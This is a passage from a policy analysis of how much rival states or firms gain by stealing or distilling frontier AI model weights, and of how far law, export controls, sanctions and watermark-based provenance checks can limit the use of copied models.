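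Horinger could still run a stolen model on a large scale. Its chips do as much arithmetic as about 32,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which is far more than the example service needs for short requests but a little under half of what it needs for long ones. Limits on memory and the links between chips could reduce its usable capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that its capacity will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

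China is shorter of chips than of data centres. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a little over twice as much. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. In usable fast memory, which a copier needs, Epoch AI puts the gap at 73-fold in 2026, narrowing to 11-fold in 2028.

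Chinese companies also smuggle chips and rent computing power abroad. Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's use of foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A spy agency would hesitate to load stolen weights onto a foreign company's machines, but it could move ordinary work abroad and use the chips this frees at home to run the stolen model.

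Estimates of the overall American advantage range from about sevenfold (Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*) to ninefold (Parrack 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*).

### A rival with a tenth of the chips

For ordinary work, a stolen model mainly lets the thief get more out of chips it already has. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that new frontier models outperform old ones and cost less to run at any given level of performance.

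Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a hard science test with OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

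Suppose this also measures how much more work a newer model does per chip. Let *k* be the rival's chips as a share of the leader's, *g* the yearly fall in cost and *L* the rival's lag in years. The rival's effective capacity, as a share of the leader's, is

k ÷ g^L

Since 13^(1/3) is about 2.4, a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips and a four-month lag has an effective capacity of 10% ÷ 2.4, or about 4% of the leader's. If it steals the leader's model, *L* becomes zero and its capacity rises to 10%. A rival a year behind starts at 10% ÷ 13, or about 0.8%, and theft also raises its capacity to 10%.

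So the laggard gains 13-fold and the close follower 2.4-fold, but each is still limited by its share of the chips. A rival with as many chips as the leader would go from 43% to 100%. The gain also fades. If both sides keep improving at the same pace, the close follower falls to 6.5% after two months and returns to 4% after four, when its own new model is as good as the stolen one.

The 13-fold figure probably overstates the thief's gain. Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips, which a thief cannot get by copying a file. Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI performance falls six times as fast as that of computing power. If they are comparing logarithms, computing power gets about 1.5 times cheaper a year, which leaves 8.5-fold for everything else and cuts the close follower's gain from 2.4-fold to 2.0-fold. Also, the cheapest model that matches an old score is often a small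 one. A thief who took OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, would not have had the smaller Luna, though it could have distilled a similar model.

Other measurements differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly price falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked posted prices for 3,208 models and found that they fell only about twofold a year after adjusting for quality. Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, perhaps because sellers can briefly charge a premium.

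| Yearly fall in cost | Before theft, four months behind | Before theft, a year behind | After theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Zhu) | 7.8% | 4.8% | 10% |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, two years after a score is first reached) | 6.0% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | 4.3% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 75-fold (Roodman and Bye, just after a score is first reached) | 2.4% | 0.1% | 10% |

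Zhu's finding that fits this example least well is that the price buyers pay per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens. If that price reflects the cost of running the models, a stolen model would do routine work no more cheaply than the rival's own. But Zhu covers prices across the whole market, while a rival choosing a model cares about the best option available. For ordinary work, the most likely figure seems to lie between the 2.1-fold and 13-fold rows.

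By Wang's figures, the United States has seven times as many chips as China and a lead of six to nine months. If progress is 13-fold a year, theft would raise China's capacity from 2–4% of America's to 14%, but the United States could still do seven times as much work. Parrack's argument that the real American edge is computing power, not a few months of research, therefore holds up well against theft, at least where the amount of work decides the outcome.

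### Where the percentages mislead

A better model can do tasks that an older one can't, but the example treats it as only cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra beat the AI Security Institute's hardest network every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Running the older model for longer may not close such a gap. Ord notes that gains from extra inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and Gwern, commenting on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, writes that it "juices your score immediately, but asymptotes hard". On tasks like these, a theft takes the rival from zero to 10%, regardless of the price index.

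Some uses also need very few running copies. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a thousand attacks on that network would cost $168,000. A rival that wants to break into one power company can do so with a tenth of the leader's chips, or even a ten-thousandth. The leader can use its extra chips to search more of its own software for flaws, but the attacker needs only one flaw that the search missed. Weapon design also needs only a few excellent designs, although somebody still has to build and test the weapon.

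The thief can also use the stolen model to train a smaller one that fits the hardware it has, with the stronger form of distillation that owners normally keep to themselves. Even with a model the size of Kimi K3, a single rack could probably generate as much training data in a day or two as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Memory requirements are therefore a weaker barrier than they look, because a thief who can borrow a big machine for a few days may not need it afterwards.

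A thief still needs a large cluster to train a new frontier model, and the owner can put more copies of the stolen model to work on research than the thief can. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. If the number is 100 million and the chips are distributed as they have been since 2022, the United States will have 72 million of those agents and China will have 10 million. Nobody knows yet how much the 62 million extra agents would add, because ten million AI researchers might already have run out of useful experiments, or of chips to run them on.

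### Who gains most from theft, and who from release

A state gains most from a theft if it has many chips and is more than a few months behind the owner. It can run the model at scale, keep it secret, and put it to military uses that need no customers. At present, China fits this description much better than any other likely thief. A company with as many chips as the owner would in theory gain more, but it couldn't sell what it had stolen. A criminal group gains a little capacity, which could do disproportionate damage, and an individual working from home gains almost nothing.

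A public release would change the order. Individuals, small companies and states with few chips would benefit much more, because they could buy access from whichever company hosted the model most cheaply. Most of the hosting capacity would be in the United States, where most of the chips are, and the hosts together have far more chips than the developer does. Criminals would also gain much more, since few could have stolen the weights from a well-guarded laboratory. A state that would otherwise have stolen the model would get the same file, but so would all its rivals.

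This ranking depends on how much chips matter, and better evidence could change it. If Zhu's flat price per task holds for the best models, theft adds little to a state's routine work, and the uses that need few copies become the main reason to worry about either event. A published test of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Huawei's 384-chip system, with speeds and costs for long sessions, would show how well a thief could run a stolen model on Chinese hardware.

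The most useful experiment would be to give two equally good research teams the same model, but one team ten times as much computing power as the other, and compare their progress after six months. If the team with less computing power kept up, a state with few chips could turn a stolen model into a competitive successor, and would belong near the top of the list.

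## Whether law can stop the use of copied weights

Anyone can photocopy a published novel, but the publisher can sue a shop that sells the copies, so the law keeps the novel excludable even though nothing physical prevents copying. An owner who loses control of a model's weights may get similar help from courts and governments, but how much depends on how the copy got out and who is using it.

### Secrecy, authorship and agreement

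Trade-secret law fits unpublished weights best. In the United States, an owner has to show that the weights are valuable because others don't have them, and that the owner took reasonable steps to keep them secret. A thief is liable, and so is anyone who gets the weights from the thief and knows, or should know, that they were stolen. If a rival company in California ran a stolen model, the owner would have a strong case.

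A leak can destroy that protection, because widely available information is not secret. The DVD industry's licensing body sued Andrew Bunner for posting DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. In 2004 a California appeals court threw out the order against him because the code had spread so widely that it was probably no longer a secret. The original leaker stays liable, but few leakers could pay what a frontier model is worth.

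Trade-secret law is harder to apply to distillation, because it lets people study a product they obtained honestly and work out how it was made. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether extracted answers count as trade secrets. The closest precedent may be a case involving Compulife, which let anyone look up life insurance quotes for free. A hacker working for its competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes, and a federal appeals court held in 2020 that taking so many could be misappropriation even though each quote was public. An AI company could argue the same about 13 million exchanges with Claude, but Compulife's quotes came from a database it had compiled, while a model generates its answers afresh. According to the Just Security article, the American anti-hacking law may suit prosecutors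 better, because the distillers used false credentials.

Copyright would survive a leak, but it may not cover weights at all, and the question is unsettled. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about a picture that Stephen Thaler credited entirely to his AI system. A training program, not a person, calculates the numbers in a weights file. Developers can reply that people chose the data, the architecture and the settings, much as a photographer chooses the scene and lets the camera record it. But copyright protects creative expression, not effort or expense, and engineers mostly choose settings because they lower the loss.

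Meta relied on copyright anyway after the LLaMA leak, sending takedown notices to sites such as GitHub. Under a 1998 law, a website isn't liable for its users' uploads if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains. The website doesn't have to judge the claim, so Meta could get download tools removed without proving that anyone can own weights. Shawn Presser, a programmer who lost a download script this way, said he would contest the notice on that point. The dispute produced no court ruling on the question, and the notices couldn't stop people from sharing the weights by torrent.

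Contracts are the remaining option. The leading American companies forbid customers to use a model's answers to develop competing models, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts a million answers online, a stranger who never accepted the terms can download them and train on them. OpenAI's terms also give customers whatever rights the company has in the answers, so it would struggle to claim copyright in them later.

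### The export control of January 2025

An export control lets the government decide who may receive the weights, whatever the owner wants. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department put model weights on its list of controlled technology for the first time. The new category, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send them to most of the world, with exceptions mainly for firms based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

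The rule did not cover published weights, as American export controls generally exempt public information. It was also meant to exempt closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so the threshold for control would have risen whenever somebody released a better open-weight model.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

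Even if the rule had survived, it would have missed many models, including most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which reportedly fell below the threshold. It might have made companies more careful about storing weights in foreign data centres, but a licence requirement would not have deterred a spy agency from stealing them.

### What Washington did about distillation in 2026

The White House addressed distillation again on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum called NSTM-4. The administration promised to share information with AI companies about distillation campaigns, develop better defences with them and "explore a range of measures" against the foreign companies responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The memorandum imposed no penalties. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think tank's policy memo, argues that NSTM-4 needs specific ways to hold distillers accountable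 and a link to the controls on chips. In June a presidential memorandum told officials to work with "willing private-sector companies" to protect frontier models from theft and replication, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

A stronger bill, H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, is before Congress. As introduced, it would give the government 180 days to identify foreign entities that had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. The State Department would publish their names. Officials would vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them, and the president could freeze their American assets.

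The bill defines an attack in terms of querying a model, so despite its title, it doesn't clearly cover someone who breaks in and copies the weights. But it covers distillation very broadly. Breaking a company's terms of service is enough, and the offender can be any foreign person, so a student in Paris who trained a small model on Claude's answers might count as an attacker. The required vote on the Entity List applies only to attacks after the first assessment. If officials took all the time allowed, the first vote would cover about a month of activity and none of the campaigns that prompted the bill.

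The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill before approving it 43–0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026), so some of these details may have changed. The bill's reliance on terms of service still drew criticism in July. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports concerns that the terms are private contracts which companies can rewrite at will, and that the public list could rest on the companies' own accusations. The suggested remedy is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence in each case.

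The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, also filed its full text as an amendment to a larger bill. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress in mid-November to pass Huizenga's bill. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a separate bipartisan proposal would have NIST write guidance on distillation.

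*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the government hadn't put any company on the Entity List for distillation. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences might reduce the need for government action. Anthropic reported in October that its new defences had cut the amount of reasoning a distiller could extract by 90 to 99%, which is more than any of these laws has achieved so far.

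Lawmakers have gone further in restricting what the government itself may use. The defence act for 2026 bars the Defense Department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek and the fund behind it, High Flyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. In November two House committee chairmen proposed extending such limits to all federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Their 12 recommendations also include measures under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction".

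| Measure | Main effect | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Shares information and considers penalties | Issued April 2026 |
| H.R. 8283 | Would name distillers and allow sanctions | Not law in mid-November 2026 |
| Defence act for 2026 | Keeps DeepSeek out of the Defense Department and off intelligence systems | Enacted |
| Senate defence bill for 2027, section 1651 | Would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten or more Chinese developers, and models derived from them | Not law in October 2026 |
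| China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670 | Would bar the whole federal government from buying such models or software built on them | Introduced October 2026 |
| House chairmen's report | Proposes wider limits on Chinese models | Recommendations only |

### Proving where a model came from

A ban on derived models works only if investigators can tell which models are derived. They can easily identify an exact copy if they can get both files to compare. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy still resembles the original.

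Even then, people can disagree about how much a resemblance between two models proves. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported that a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model closely matched one in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied building on Alibaba's model, and no agreed standard existed for deciding who was right.

A distilled model shares no weights with its teacher, so investigators have to look at its behaviour. If a model calls itself Claude, that is grounds for suspecting it was distilled from Claude, but it may have learned to do so from chatbot conversations on the web.

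A watermark is better evidence. The developer uses a secret key to mark half of the possible tokens at each step as "green", and makes its model choose green tokens slightly more often. A student trained on the answers picks up some of the same bias. If *G* of the *n* tokens in the student's text are green, the excess in standard deviations is

z = (G − n/2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2)

If 51% of the tokens in a sample of 1,000 are green, *z* is only 0.6, and a value that high would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, the same 51% gives a *z* of 6.3, which has less than a one-in-a-billion probability of occurring by chance. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues could detect such traces under favourable conditions when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked.

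But this proves only that the student learned from the teacher's text. Customers often post chatbot answers online, and a developer could have collected them there without opening an account. To prove a breach, the owner needs records of who asked what. H.R. 8283 would let officials infer a distiller's purpose from such records, for example from coordinated accounts or queries timed to another model's development. The owner may not be able to get these records when customers use the model through a cloud company. CNAS points out that Amazon promises customers it won't share their questions or the answers with the model's developer.

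The government needs less proof to put a company on the Entity List than a private owner would need in court. Officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. According to Just Security, the evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets that standard. The lower standard makes the Entity List quicker to use than a lawsuit, but it also makes officials more likely to list a company by mistake.

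### Foreign courts and slow ones

American courts can punish a foreign company that does business in the United States, but the process can take years. Motorola sued Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, in 2017 over source code that engineers had taken with them when they changed employers. A jury awarded Motorola $765 million in 2020, and an appeals court ruled in 2024 that it could recover damages even for some of Hytera's sales outside the United States. Seven years is a long time when free rivals match a model in about six months. A judge can order a company to stop much sooner, but a company with no American business can ignore the order. Just Security concedes that indictments of people in China would also be difficult to enforce.

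Sanctions don't have to go through the courts, but China can retaliate. Just Security considers restrictions on critical minerals China's most consequential option, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths itself.

### Developers who trained on other people's work

American AI companies trained their own models on books, articles and websites, often without asking the owners. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had earlier ruled that American copyright law allowed training on the books without permission, as fair use, but did not allow keeping the pirated copies. A distiller can make the same fair use argument about training on a chatbot's answers.

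The companies can reply that distillers lied to get accounts and are building direct substitutes, and harm to the original's market does count against fair use. But their position is still awkward because, as Johnson (2026) notes in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, it is far from clear who ultimately owns the data in AI systems. A general rule that training in breach of a website's terms is theft could also catch American developers. H.R. 8283 avoids this problem by applying only to foreigners, which may help it politically but makes it harder to ask other countries to adopt the same principle. None of these objections excuses breaking into a company and copying its weights.

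### Markets, clouds and capital

The best case for law is that it can make a copy less valuable without erasing it. Few people own the chips to run a large model, so most users of a leaked one would need a hosting company. Amazon or Microsoft would be very unlikely to host a model that a court had declared stolen, and a listed company's lawyers wouldn't let its staff build a product on one. If such corporate customers bring in 90% of a model's revenue, a leak directly threatens at most the other 10%.

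Just Security proposes increasing the pressure on distillers in stages. The government would first add them to the Entity List, then stop American cloud companies from providing them with computing power for training, and finally freeze their assets. At that point a cloud company in a third country would have to choose between a Chinese customer and access to the American financial system. Other lists could restrict American investment in the distillers and keep their products out of defence contracts.

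The record so far suggests that legal restrictions will have only modest effects. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the Entity List since January 2025, yet in 2026 it produced GLM-5.3, which has advanced hacking capabilities. It might have done better with free access to American chips. Other listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get round the restrictions. The United States wrote a rule to close that gap but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

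Published weights are the hardest to keep out. American trade officials can block imported goods made with stolen secrets, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that this power doesn't extend to files sent over the internet. The emergency powers law behind most sanctions also has an exception for "informational materials", which judges used in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. A court might apply that exception to a free model too. Sanctions would also make things difficult for American companies that have already built products on permissively licensed Chinese models.

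The law is therefore most effective at stopping a business from using copied weights when that business wants American customers, chips or investors. It is less effective against an army that runs a stolen model on its own chips, because the army needs none of these.
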